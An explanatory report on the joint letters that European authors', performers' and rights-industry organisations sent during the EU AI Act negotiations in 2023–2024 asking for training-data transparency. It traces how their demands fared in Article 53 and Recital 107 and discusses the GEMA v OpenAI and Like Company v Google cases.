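# European creative-sector letters on training-data transparency in the EU AI Act, 2023–2024

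## What was being negotiated, and who wrote the letters?

Between July 2023 and October 2024, European organisations of authors, performers, publishers, and music and film producers sent joint letters to the people negotiating, and later applying, the AI Act. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. The letters concern one part of it, the treatment of training data. Developers of chatbots, image generators and music generators train their models on very large collections of text, pictures, sound and video. They copy much of this material from the web, and copyright protects a good deal of it. The signatories wanted developers to respect that copyright and disclose what they had used.

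They wrote in 2023 because ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had made generative AI a mass product while the EU was still drafting the AI Act. A rule about copying would most obviously belong in copyright law, but the AI Act was the remaining option because the European Commission had said it had no plans to revise the EU's 2019 copyright directive, as the law firm Freshfields reported in *Has copyright caught up with the AI Act?* (2023).

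### The draft law and the copyright exception

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product safety law. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of copyright scholars, contrasts it with the 2019 directive, which protects private rights country by country, while the AI Act sets public-law conditions for importing AI products into the EU and using them there. The 2021 draft did not cover copyright or models with no fixed purpose. The Council, which represents the member states, added language on "general purpose AI" in 2022, as Hendrix (2023) noted in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*. It settled its position that December, within days of ChatGPT's release. The European Parliament was slower, so it had time to react to ChatGPT. Its members wrote separate duties for providers of "foundation models", which the final Act calls general-purpose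 AI models. These models can perform many different tasks and include those behind chatbots. A provider is the company or body that develops a model and places it on the EU market.

Training involves copying, and in the EU anyone who copies a protected work needs either the rightsholder's permission or a statutory exception. Rightsholders own copyright or a related right, the separate right that performers and producers hold in performances and recordings. The 2019 directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines broadly as automated analysis of digital text and data to find information such as patterns and trends. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine for scientific purposes, and rightsholders cannot block this mining. Article 4 covers everyone else, including commercial companies, provided they have lawful access to the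 work and the rightsholder has not expressly reserved the right to mine it. That reservation, under Article 4(3), is the opt-out. For works on the open web, the directive mentions machine-readable means of making the reservation, such as metadata or a site's terms and conditions.

If Article 4 covers generative AI, developers may train on any lawfully accessible work whose owner has not opted out. Otherwise, they need permission unless another exception applies. Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*, a scholar's analysis from spring 2023, interprets the directive's definition as broad enough to cover many training activities. Creators' organisations dispute this, and 13 of them repeated their objection in a joint statement of 25 April 2024, which Music Austria reported in *Gemeinsame Erklärung zu generativer künstlicher Intelligenz und dem EU AI Act* (2024).

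Even on the friendlier reading, the opt-out is hard to use in practice because a rightsholder has to know that somebody has used a work, or plans to. By late April 2023, artists and other owners had used a tool from the company Spawning to remove more than a billion artworks from the training set of the image generator Stable Diffusion, according to Spawning figures cited in the Wolters Kluwer analysis. This was possible because the dataset was public. If a developer keeps its dataset private, a photographer can still reserve rights but cannot check whether the reservation has been honoured. Freshfields listed further complaints from the creative industries in the same months: there was no agreed way to opt out, developers could get around an opt-out by taking the same material from another database, and authors received no payment under the exception.

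### Parliament's clause

Creators' groups asked for transparency before Parliament had a text on the subject. Six federations of authors and performers published "True culture needs originals" on 9 February 2023, three months before the committee vote on Parliament's draft and four before the vote of the full house. Their text, given in the European Writers' Council's *Joint statement from authors' and performers' organisations on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), objected mainly to an exception that the Council of the EU had written into Article 52, the draft's duty to label AI-generated content. The federations also complained that developers trained on members' works without consent or knowledge, and they called for maximum transparency, but they proposed no rule on disclosing training data. A German alliance of more than 40 associations followed on 19 April with the Authors' Rights Initiative's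 *Authors and Performers Call for Safeguards Around Generative AI* (2023).

A leaked version of Parliament's draft from that spring would have required providers of generative models to publish "a summary" of their use of copyrighted training data. By mid-May the wording was stricter. Article 28b(4)(c), which Freshfields quoted in full, required providers to document and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary of the use of training data protected under copyright law". This applied to providers of foundation models meant for generative AI and to companies that turn someone else's foundation model into a generative system. A breach could cost up to €10 million or 2% of annual turnover, whichever was higher. The full Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official record, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

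Support also came from outside the rights industries. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the open licences of that name, called the clause potentially sensible in *European Parliament Gives Green Light to AI Act* (Creative Commons, 2023), particularly for rightsholders who want to use the opt-out. The drafting, however, raised practical problems. As Freshfields pointed out, the EU has no copyright register, so whether a given text or image is protected is a legal question that sometimes takes a court to answer. The Wolters Kluwer analysis of the leaked version argued that nobody could comply if the aim was an itemised list of protected works with their owners. It attributed the clause's vagueness to its being added at the last minute, without any study of its likely effects.

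### The trilogue and the timing of the letters

The June vote opened the trilogue, a closed negotiation in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the text of a law. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) sets out the three versions they had to reconcile: the Commission's of 2021, the Council's of December 2022 and Parliament's of June 2023. The requirement to summarise copyrighted training data came from Parliament's version, so it needed the agreement of the other two sides to become law. This explains when most of the letters were sent and to whom.

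*European creators and right holders call for meaningful transparency obligations* (IFPI, 2023) came from a coalition of industry federations and was addressed to the EU institutions as a whole. Unions and federations of individual creators wrote on the same occasion, in the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Draft AI Act* (European Federation of Journalists, 2023). They had issued a statement with nearly the same title in July, which Hasbrouck quoted in *Authors', Performers' And Other Creative Workers' Organisations Joint Statement On Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Two more letters followed in October, the month of a trilogue meeting that the *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (Creative Commons, 2023) described as key. *Putting an end to AI black boxes, unmitigated harms and unfair exploitation* (BVPA, 2023) came from the press, and *For the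 sake of the book chain and democracy* (European Writers' Council, 2023) came from the book trade.

National governments mattered because they make up the Council. France, usually an ally of the creative sector in Brussels, had begun to voice reservations about transparency duties, according to CEPIC's *Let's build a world-class AI that respects literary and artistic property rights* (2023). French organisations therefore wrote to their prime minister. The Collectif de la création et des industries culturelles' *Construisons maintenant une IA de rang mondial* (2023) asked the government not to rally other member states against Article 28b(4). By late November the creators' federations were alarmed by attempts to replace binding duties with self-regulation, and they wrote again in the European Writers' Council's *For an innovation and creator friendly AI Act* (2023).

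The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and COREPER, the committee of member states' ambassadors, approved the text on 2 February 2024. Two letters preceded that meeting. *Open letter from the cultural, creative and media industries* (2024) came from the Copyright Initiative, the German alliance behind the April 2023 call, and industry associations. *European creators and rightsholders call for the approval* (2024) came from the Society of Audiovisual Authors. The last two letters were about how the Act would work in practice. They were IMPALA's *Joint Statement from European Creators and Rightsholders* (2024), issued on the day Parliament approved the Act, and CISAC's *Joint letter of creators and rightholders organisations* (2024).

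| Date | Who signed | Signatories | Addressees | Text published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July 2023 | Industry coalition | 12 | EU institutions | IFPI |
| 26 September 2023 | Creative workers' coalition | 13 | EU institutions | European Federation of Journalists |
| 29 September 2023 | French creative-sector organisations | 73 | Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne, with copies to Commissioner Thierry Breton and French ministers | Collectif de la création et des industries culturelles |
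| October 2023 | Journalists and press publishers | 4 | AI Act negotiators | BVPA |
| 18 October 2023 | Writers, book publishers and booksellers | 3 | Parliament and Council | European Writers' Council |
| 23 November 2023 | Creative workers' coalition | 13 | EU policymakers | European Writers' Council |
| 26 January 2024 | German authors', performers' and industry associations | 61 | Chancellor Olaf Scholz, three federal ministers and the minister of state for culture | Copyright Initiative |
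| 1 February 2024 | Enlarged industry coalition | "over 200" | Member states | Society of Audiovisual Authors |
| 13 March 2024 | Industry coalition | 18 | European Parliament | IMPALA |
| 29 October 2024 | Industry coalition with some creators' federations | 24 | Members of Parliament, incoming commissioners, member states | CISAC |

Some of these dates and figures differ from those in other sources. The French letter is dated 29 September, but CEPIC posted its English translation only on 18 October and counted 70 signatories. The law firm Akin Gump's *Writers Plead for Transparency Obligations on Generative AI* (2023) dates the book-trade statement 19 October, a day later than the writers' own page. The figure of over 200 for February 2024 comes from the coalition, but the list in CEPIC's *EU AI Act Statement* (2024) ends at 106.

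### Companies that own rights, people who create works

The industry coalition of July 2023 consisted mostly of trade associations. IFPI represents the recording industry and has some 8,000 members. ICMP represents music publishers, which manage rights in songs rather than recordings, and says it covers about 90% of the world's commercially released music. FEP brings together 29 national associations of book and journal publishers. Three bodies represented the press: ENPA for newspapers, EMMA for magazines, and the European Publishers Council for the chairmen and chief executives of large media groups. GESAC is harder to classify as a trade association because its 32 members are authors' societies, which license works on behalf of composers, writers and other authors and pay out the proceeds. It claims to represent over one million creators and rights holders.

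The creative workers' coalition brought together unions and professional associations. The European Writers' Council (EWC) represents 49 writers' and translators' associations and, by its own count, more than 220,000 authors. FIA represents actors' unions in about 70 countries, and FIM represents musicians' unions in about 65. FERA represents more than 20,000 film and television directors, ECSA more than 30,000 composers and songwriters, and the European Federation of Journalists (EFJ) 320,000 journalists. The other seven signatories included federations of literary translators, screenwriters and voice actors.

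All these figures are the organisations' own, and adding them up would count some members more than once. EFJ is the European arm of the International Federation of Journalists, which signed the same statements and reports 600,000 members. A film composer may be counted once through ECSA and again through an authors' society in GESAC. The CEPIC list includes both IFPI and 18 national record-industry groups, and it includes the academic publishers' association STM as well as Elsevier and Springer Nature. Some figures also changed oddly over time. EWC went from over 160,000 authors in February 2023 to over 220,000 in September while gaining only three member associations. EFJ reported 73 member organisations in 2023 and 58 in October 2024, but 320,000 journalists both times.

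Both coalitions needed to know what was in the training data, but their interests can diverge once somebody starts paying for it. A novelist or session musician often signs rights over to a publisher or record company, which may then be the party entitled to opt out, negotiate with an AI developer and collect the fee. What reaches the novelist depends on the contract. The Wolters Kluwer analysis cites a warning from the writers Trendacosta and Doctorow that a few dominant companies will require artists to sign away their "training rights" for reduced pay. GEMA's *Authors meet European policymakers in Brussels* records that GESAC has campaigned against exploitative buy-out contracts, in which a creator typically gives up future royalties for a single payment. The European Copyright Society has since called for fair remuneration of authors and performers even where someone has exercised the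 opt-out. Performers also worry that a model can imitate their voice or face as well as a recording, which copyright does not fully address. The creative workers therefore wrote about consent, likeness and personal data, while the industry federations wrote about licences.

Even so, the two sides sometimes signed letters together. EFJ signed with the newspaper and magazine publishers in October 2023, and EWC signed with the book publishers and booksellers the same month. In France, performers' unions signed alongside record producers and cinema owners. Both the trade union confederation DGB and the private broadcasters' association VAUNET signed the German letter.

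The merger was only partial at European level. All 12 industry federations from July 2023 signed the letter of 29 October 2024, along with four of the 13 creative workers' organisations: ECSA, EFJ, FERA and IAO, which represents featured music artists. EWC, FIA and FIM were among the nine that did not sign. The letter does not address the opt-out or how companies should divide licence income with authors. Creators' federations have also continued to write separately. The European Writers' Council lists a joint letter from 14 authors' and performers' federations to Parliament's culture committee in March 2026.

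## What did the 2023 letters ask for, and does their argument hold?

The organisations that wrote in 2023 generally welcomed Parliament's clause, which required only a summary of copyrighted training data, but thought it too weak. Most signatories wanted records of individual works, and the creative workers also wanted a say in whether developers could train on their work.

### The demands

The industry coalition set out the most complete scheme in July. In the text given in GESAC's *AI Act and use of copyright-protected content in AI systems*, it called on developers and deployers (the businesses that put an AI system to use) to keep detailed records of the works they had used and the basis on which they had accessed them. The records would go back to the start of development, and rightsholders would be able to see them. The duty would apply to any system available in the EU, or whose output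 people used there, wherever it was trained. The coalition wanted to prevent "AI laundering", its term for training a model under another country's law and then offering it in Europe.

The coalition asked for the law to presume that a company had used "the data in question" if it failed to keep records. This was a bold request, because a claimant normally has to prove copying. If a publisher sued a developer that had no records, the developer would have to disprove copying. The coalition did not explain which data would be "in question", and for a developer with no records the phrase could cover almost anything.

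The coalition also read Parliament's clause too broadly. It described a duty to record training data and disclose it in enough detail for rightsholders to identify and enforce their rights, but the clause required only a summary.

In their October letter, published by BVPA, journalists and press publishers called the summary clause unclear and difficult to implement, and argued that a summary would not tell rightsholders whether a developer had used their content. They proposed that AI systems should "automatically record" everything fed into them for "training, input or any other purpose". The word "input" matters to news publishers because a chatbot can fetch an article to answer a user's question even if the model never trained on it. A full log would cover both uses. The signatories added that it would help people check the material behind a chatbot's answer for disinformation and bias.

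The French organisations asked their prime minister to support a detailed list of works and their sources, open to rightsholders. In CEPIC's translation, they called Parliament's summary "woefully inadequate" and complained that authors could not find out whether a dataset included their work or when it was added. They also worried about companies taking over projects that began as research, since a research dataset may lawfully contain works whose owners have refused commercial mining.

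Writers, book publishers and booksellers focused on piracy. According to Akin Gump's summary of their October statement, they accused developers of illegally using millions of copyrighted books and urged lawmakers to act.

In its September statement, published by the European Federation of Journalists, the creative workers' coalition asked for informed consent and fair pay as well as disclosure. It wanted authors and performers to know when a developer uses or plans to use their work, and to be able to agree, refuse, or negotiate the purpose and length of the use. It wanted the transparency duty to cover personal data as well as protected works. It also asked for visible or audible labels on AI-generated and AI-altered content, and rejected broad exemptions for satire, fiction and art.

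In November the same 13 organisations asked for strong record-keeping and for deployers to prove that training had complied with EU and national law. This would have moved the burden of proof away from the rightsholder, as would the industry coalition's presumption of use.

### The split over the opt-out

In the European Writers' Council's text of the November statement, creative workers also made a request found in none of the other letters. They asked that the AI Act not mention specific mechanisms, such as Article 4 of the copyright directive, which had "yet to prove their legitimacy and effectiveness". They therefore wanted the Act to impose a strong transparency duty without mentioning the Article 4 opt-out.

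The request came while negotiators were considering the opposite. Spain, which chaired the Council in late 2023, had proposed that providers show they had taken adequate measures to comply with the opt-out, according to COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and wider access to culture. That would be useful to rightsholders who accept Article 4 but a risk to those who deny that it ever covered generative AI, because a law requiring developers to respect opt-outs implies that they may use everything else. The creative workers did not state this reasoning, but it fits their September statement, in which they said that lawmakers had first allowed mining for research and trend analysis and that the law had to reflect its new use in generating content.

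The press organisations, by contrast, treated the opt-out as a right their members already had. They wrote that transparency was "not about changing copyright rules" and that only transparency would show whether developers had taken an opt-out into account. The French organisations likewise asked for no new intellectual property rules and listed ignored opt-outs among the abuses they wanted to stop.

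The underlying disagreement is over whether developers may use a work because its creator has not objected. Under an opt-out, a photographer who has never heard of text and data mining has in effect allowed it, whereas a consent requirement would make the developer ask her first. A newspaper group with lawyers and control of its own website can accept an opt-out more easily than an illustrator whose pictures are on other people's sites. The two camps overlapped, however. The European Federation of Journalists relied on the opt-out when it signed the press letter in October, then questioned the opt-out's legitimacy when it signed the creative workers' statement in November.

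### The argument for disclosure

Both camps could ask for transparency because they shared an argument that works with either an opt-out or a consent rule:

1. A rightsholder can enforce a right only against uses she can find out about.
2. Developers train models in private, on copies that outsiders cannot inspect.
3. Without disclosure, then, she cannot tell whether a developer has ignored her opt-out, and she cannot show that it needs a licence from her.

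The creative workers put this most strongly, writing that without strict transparency, none of the protections in the copyright directive or in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had the "slightest chance to work".

It is hard to dispute that an owner has to know about a use before she can object to it. But training may not always be hidden, since a model sometimes reproduces its training material. The French organisations themselves complained of AI systems reproducing whole passages of *Harry Potter*. The argument also doesn't establish how much developers should disclose, which is what the signatories and Parliament disagreed about.

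Suppose a novelist reserved her text and data mining rights in January 2022, in her ebook's metadata and on the website that sells it. A company releases a chatbot in 2023, and she wants to know whether the company trained it on her novel.

If the company published a list of works with sources and dates, she could look up her book. An entry showing that the company copied it from the shop's website in March 2022 would be evidence that the company had ignored her opt-out. An entry naming a pirate library would give her grounds for complaint even without an opt-out, because Article 4 requires lawful access. If the company had made a lawful copy in 2021, she would learn that she had probably objected too late. Finding no entry would reassure her only if she trusted the list to be complete, and even a carefully compiled list might miss long extracts on review sites and fan pages.

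A list of datasets would help her if it named a public collection of ebooks. She could search that collection and get nearly the same answer, though she would not know whether the company had removed some books before training. But if the list gave only "books dataset, compiled in-house", she would have nothing to search.

From a narrative summary, she might learn that the company had used books, news and web pages from public and licensed sources. She would know that it had trained on books, but not which ones, so she could not base a complaint on that. The press organisations were right that a summary can fail in its purpose, but one that names its sources may be nearly as useful as a dataset list.

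### Is a list of works practical?

Creative Commons and COMMUNIA agreed that creators need transparency, but they objected to the form it took in both Parliament's clause and the lists that rightsholders wanted.

Parliament's clause covered only training data protected by copyright. In their joint statement of 23 October 2023, published by Creative Commons, the two organisations and their co-signatories supported transparency about training data in general. COMMUNIA argued separately that the limit was arbitrary and perhaps technically infeasible. A developer would have to separate protected from unprotected material before summarising the protected part, and would have no copyright register to consult. A web crawl mixes new articles with works whose copyright has expired, official documents, and text too short or routine to qualify for copyright.

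This is a good objection to Parliament's wording, but it does not apply to the press organisations' proposal, because recording everything does not require deciding what copyright protects. The publishers' position on scope was closer to COMMUNIA's than to Parliament's.

The two sides disagreed about how detailed the disclosure should be. Signatories of the joint statement rejected listing every item as impractical and unnecessary for checking compliance with opt-outs. They also wanted lighter duties for small companies, non-commercial developers and open-source projects, arguing that otherwise only large firms could afford to comply. COMMUNIA proposed that developers disclose the websites and other sources they had taken data from, and the machine-readable opt-out signals they had respected.

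In the rightsholders' letters, the French organisations replied that access to sources and the retention of training information were "simple to put in place". The press organisations said that automatic recording was technically feasible and would not burden providers disproportionately. Neither letter included a technical description or a cost estimate.

Their claim is more convincing for a log of downloads than for a list of works. A program that downloads web pages can save each address and the date. Identifying the works at those addresses by title and author is much harder, because one page may contain several works and a pirated file may have no reliable label. A developer also cannot automatically record what it did years ago, which is a problem for the industry coalition's demand that records go back to the start of development.

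COMMUNIA's view that a list of websites is enough holds best for rightsholders who control the sites where their work appears. A newspaper that blocks crawlers on its own domain can look for that domain in the list. But other people may have uploaded the novelist's book to sites where her opt-out is not attached. If the list included a known pirate library, she could check whether it held her book and would have good grounds for suspicion, but she could not prove that the developer had copied the book from there, which is the kind of copying the book trade complained about.

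### Like Company v Google

If the signatories were right, rightsholders who cannot see the training data are likely to struggle in court. *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25), the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice, partly supports this.

Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued Google in Budapest, alleging that Google had trained the models behind its Gemini chatbot on the company's articles and that Gemini had reproduced them in answers between June 2023 and May 2024. Its example was an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026) recounts in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that a user asked Gemini to summarise the article, and the chatbot described a pool, with measurements, that the article never mentioned. The Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two of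 them about training.

On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union, recommended that the judges refuse to answer the training questions because he considered them hypothetical. The Court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises his two reasons. First, there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini's models on Like Company's articles. Second, Like Company relied on the special right of press publishers, which covers only "online use" of a press publication, and training is not such a use.

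In his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) accepted that Gemini had "presumably" used the company's articles to answer users' questions, but found nothing to support the same assumption about training. The opinion's table of contents reflects this difference. Outsiders can read a chatbot's answers but cannot inspect its training data. The answers also did not help Like Company prove that Gemini had been trained on its articles. Hong reported for Courthouse News that Google's lawyer conceded at the hearing that statistical systems cannot completely rule out memorising text, but said there was no evidence that this model had reproduced specific articles.

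The signatories had warned about this lack of evidence. A list of works might have supplied it, and so might the industry coalition's presumption of use if Google had kept no records. But the claim would still have failed, because the press publishers' right would not have covered training and Like Company had confirmed at the hearing that it was not claiming copyright in the articles.

Szpunar added, for completeness, that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works, so even a copyright claim might have failed. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), he insisted that the exception applies only if the developer has lawful access and the rightsholder has not opted out. He accepted robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a site to avoid, as a valid way to opt out. He pointed to the training-data summary that the AI Act requires as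 a way to check whether a developer had respected an opt-out. This supports the signatories' view that enforcement depends on disclosure, but it assumes that the summary is detailed enough to be useful.

Szpunar's reading of Article 4 also goes against the creative workers, who doubted that the opt-out was a legitimate rule for generative AI. He described some of his views on the hypothetical questions as provisional, and the judges, who have not yet ruled, do not have to follow him. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, described the case as still before the Court on 16 November, and the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* ends with the opinion. The judges may also say little about training. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*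 calls the reference "factually murky" and urges caution.

Schrepel's analysis casts doubt on the signatories' further claim that disclosure would strengthen demands for licences. Szpunar thought publishers had a strong bargaining position because chatbots need news. But he also noted that Google uses the same bots for its chatbot and its search engine, so a publisher that blocks them may become harder to find in search results. Schrepel concludes that such a publisher cannot easily refuse a bad offer. This problem concerns live retrieval more than training, for which Google offers a separate opt-out signal, but it shows that a publisher can know its work is being used and still have little power to charge for it.

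### GEMA v OpenAI

A year earlier, a rightsholder had won without any disclosure of training data. GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". GEMA alleged that OpenAI had used them to train GPT-4 and GPT-4o without a licence, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025) describes how ChatGPT produced complete lyrics in response to very simple prompts, which GEMA argued proved that the lyrics had been used in training.

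On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court largely agreed with GEMA. It held that a model that has memorised lyrics contains a reproduction of them, and that the chatbot makes another when it delivers them to a user (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). In the court's view, the text and data mining exception covered the copying needed to build the dataset but not the training of the model. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) records that GEMA won an injunction, damages and an order for information. OpenAI therefore had to disclose some information, but only after GEMA had shown by other means that the lyrics were used. The judgment is not final, and HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

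The creative workers' claim that copyright had no chance without transparency was therefore too strong. GEMA's method, however, depends on the model having memorised the work. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the copyright blog IPKat, cites an estimate that language models store about 3.6 bits per parameter, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The post calculates that a model with a billion parameters would store roughly 450 megabytes, while training sets are hundreds of gigabytes or more. It argues from this that courts should demand statistically robust evidence before they treat a model as a copy. The figure also supports the signatories' case, because it means a developer can train on many works that the model will never reproduce. Famous lyrics are unusually easy to recover because many websites repeat them. A novelist with a modest readership could prompt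 a chatbot for days, get nothing recognisable and still not know whether the developer had used her book.

Under the Munich ruling, a rightsholder whose work the model has memorised can win whether or not she opted out. Other rightsholders are closer to the position Szpunar describes, in which the exception permits the copying unless the owner opted out or the developer lacked lawful access. Even if they found their work on a list, they would still need to know where and when the developer got the copy, so the industry coalition's request for the basis of access matters as much as its request for the names of the works.

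## How much of what they asked for reached Article 53?

Article 53 of the AI Act kept Parliament's requirement for a public summary of training data and added one for a copyright policy. It left out the lists of works, the automatic records and the presumption of use. For several weeks in November 2023 the summary was at risk too, because three large governments wanted no binding rules for foundation models.

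### The last weeks of the trilogue

Spain, negotiating for the Council, was sceptical of Parliament's disclosure duty, according to a document seen by the news service MLex. By November the copyright question had become part of a larger dispute about foundation models. Spain proposed tiered rules that were stricter for more powerful models.

On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against this approach. They argued that the risks come from how people apply AI systems, not from the underlying technology, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. They wanted a code of conduct under which developers would publish technical data sheets about their models, the intended uses and the results of bias studies. Companies would face no penalties at first, and later only for repeated breaches. Bertuzzi (2024), who covered the negotiations for Euractiv,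 explains that the three governments did not want to hold back European start-ups such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, which might challenge American companies.

Such a code would have replaced Parliament's binding summary requirement and the other duties on foundation models. Seven weeks after the French organisations wrote to their prime minister to protect Parliament's clause, France was leading an attempt to remove it along with the rest of those duties.

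On 27 November six associations of software and internet companies attacked the copyright duties in a joint letter, DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023). They argued that EU copyright law already dealt with training through the text and data mining exception and its opt-out. They also thought copyright rules did not belong in a law about health, safety and fundamental rights, and complained that lawmakers were adding them late, without an impact assessment or consultation. The complaint about process was fair, but the opt-out did not address the creative sector's main concern, that rightsholders could not check whether developers respected opt-outs.

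The creative workers' coalition had asked four days earlier, for the opposite reason, that the Act not mention Article 4. Either request would have kept the Act from including a duty to respect opt-outs, but neither succeeded.

The Commission had meanwhile offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, according to Taylor Wessing (2023). Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that Parliament's negotiators were open to a code of conduct if it came with basic obligations. On 28 November, Spain sent the other governments a new draft, included in the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). It contained both copyright duties in nearly final wording, including the reference to opt-outs under Article 4(3). The last trilogue ran from 6 to 8 December and ended in a deal under which all providers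 would have transparency duties and those with the most powerful models would have more.

### The two duties in Article 53

Article 53(1)(c) requires each provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, the provider must "identify and comply with, including through state of the art technologies", the opt-outs rightsholders have made under Article 4(3). A company that crawls the web therefore needs a way to detect machine-readable opt-outs and act on them.

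Article 53(1)(d) requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training" of each model. The summary has to follow a template from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises those providers.

It is less clear whether the copyright policy must also be public. The European Copyright Society argues that it must, because Article 53(1)(a) restricts a model's technical documentation to the authorities, while Article 53(1)(c) has no such limit. But lawmakers wrote "make publicly available" into the duty on summaries and left it out of the duty on policies, which suggests that the policy need not be public.

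The technical documentation comes closer to the records that the industry coalition wanted. Spain's November draft required it to cover the type and origin of the training data and how the provider had obtained and selected them. Providers give this documentation to the AI Office or national authorities on request, but rightsholders do not see it. Margoni and King (2026) describe a deliberate division in the Act, in which sensitive information goes to a narrow audience under confidentiality and the public gets what it needs for accountability.

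Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless their model poses a systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because releasing a model under an open licence does not necessarily reveal what it was trained on.

Lawmakers explained both copyright duties in the Act's recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot create duties. Under Recital 106, any provider that places a model on the EU market should have a copyright policy, "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training took place. The stated aim is to stop providers from gaining an advantage through lower copyright standards elsewhere. That aim closely matches the industry coalition's complaint about "AI laundering".

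Its legal effect is uncertain. A company might copy European novels and train a model in the United States, then offer the model in the EU. The EU can require a copyright policy as a condition of selling the model, but it is much less clear that an EU opt-out could make the earlier copying unlawful. COMMUNIA raised this problem within weeks of the deal, and the European Copyright Society later listed the duties' territorial reach among the points needing clarification.

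Under Recital 108, the AI Office should monitor whether providers have put in place a copyright policy and published a summary of their training content, but without a "work-by-work assessment" of the training data. A novelist who suspects that a company trained on her book therefore cannot expect the AI Office to look for it.

### How Recital 107 changed after the deal

Recital 107 addresses how much a "sufficiently detailed" summary should contain, and negotiators changed it after the December deal. On 11 December, Paul Keller of the think tank Open Future quoted an earlier version in *A first look at the copyright relevant parts* (2023), using a text that POLITICO had published on 6 December. In that version, the summary was to be "comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". A provider could, for example, list the main data collections it had used and describe its other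 sources in a narrative.

The final text, in the EU AI Act's *Recital 107*, has three additions:

- The summary now has to be only "generally" comprehensive.
- It should take account of "the need to protect trade secrets and confidential business information".
- It should help "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders" to exercise and enforce their rights.

These additions were made between 6 December 2023 and 26 January 2024. The phrase about enforcing rights now comes between "technically detailed" and the examples, and Keller's unbroken quotation has nothing between them. The phrase about trade secrets opens the sentence, so he could have left it out. But COMMUNIA quoted a leaked version as beginning "(t)his summary", and the bracketed small "t" suggests that the original sentence started there. All three additions are in the text that Belgium, which had taken over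 the Council presidency, sent to the ambassadors on 26 January. According to the covering note in Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), negotiators aligned the recitals with the articles that month, so January is the most likely date.

France probably secured the wording on trade secrets. After the ambassadors' vote, Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reported that Paris had "ensured that business secrecy was included in a recital". The French economy ministry told the agency that France now supported the text because "we have been heard". The ministry had just dropped its opposition, so it had an incentive to present the result as a success, but the wording does match what France had demanded.

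COMMUNIA's *AI Act* (2024), citing Le Monde, reports that the French government opposed any public summary of training data and proposed that a third party collect rightsholders' requests and pass them to AI companies. COMMUNIA replied that researchers and the public also need to know what developers train on, and that the scheme was impractical because everyone who publishes online is a rightsholder.

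The French idea might have had an advantage for some of the letter-writers, though. A third party with access to the full dataset could tell a novelist whether her book was in it, which a list of data collections may not do. This advantage would have depended on companies being required to answer, and a voluntary service would have left her worse off than a public summary.

It is unclear who asked for the wording on enforcing rights. The French culture ministry may have, since Bertuzzi reported that it disagreed with the economy ministry out of concern for rightsholders. Parliament could also have asked for it, since the Council needed Parliament's agreement to settle the text. No account of the January talks confirms either possibility.

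Each side can cite one of the two phrases. A company that describes a source only as "books dataset, compiled in-house" can say that the details are a trade secret. The novelist can answer that such an entry does not help her enforce her rights. Margoni and King add that the Act's confidentiality rule, Article 78, is subject to the limits in the EU's trade secrets directive, which allows some disclosures in the public interest. A provider therefore cannot end the argument just by calling its data sources secret.

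Keller thought even the December wording struck the right balance. He believed high-level descriptions would let outsiders judge whether a provider had trained on lawfully accessible sources. That is plausible if the provider names its sources, but not if it writes only "publicly available web data". COMMUNIA was more cautious about private datasets. It wanted conditional access to them through a data trust, an intermediary that could confirm legal compliance, but the Act does not provide for one.

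### Demands and results

| Demand | Who made it | Result in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Binding disclosure of training data | All the 2023 signatories | Yes: a public summary under Article 53(1)(d) |
| Records or a list of individual works, open to rightsholders | Industry coalition, French organisations | No: Recital 107 suggests listing the main data collections |
| Automatic recording of everything fed into a system | Journalists and press publishers | No |
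| Presumption of use if a company kept no records | Industry coalition | No |
| Proof from deployers that training was lawful | Creative workers' coalition | No |
| Informed consent and fair pay | Creative workers' coalition | No |
| No mention of the Article 4 opt-out | Creative workers' coalition | No: Article 53(1)(c) refers to it |
| The same duties for models trained abroad | Industry coalition | Partly: Recital 106 covers the copyright policy |
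| Visible or audible labels on AI-generated content | Creative workers' coalition | Partly: providers must mark output in machine-readable form |
| Disclosure covering all training content | Creative Commons and COMMUNIA | Yes: Article 53(1)(d) is not limited to copyrighted data |
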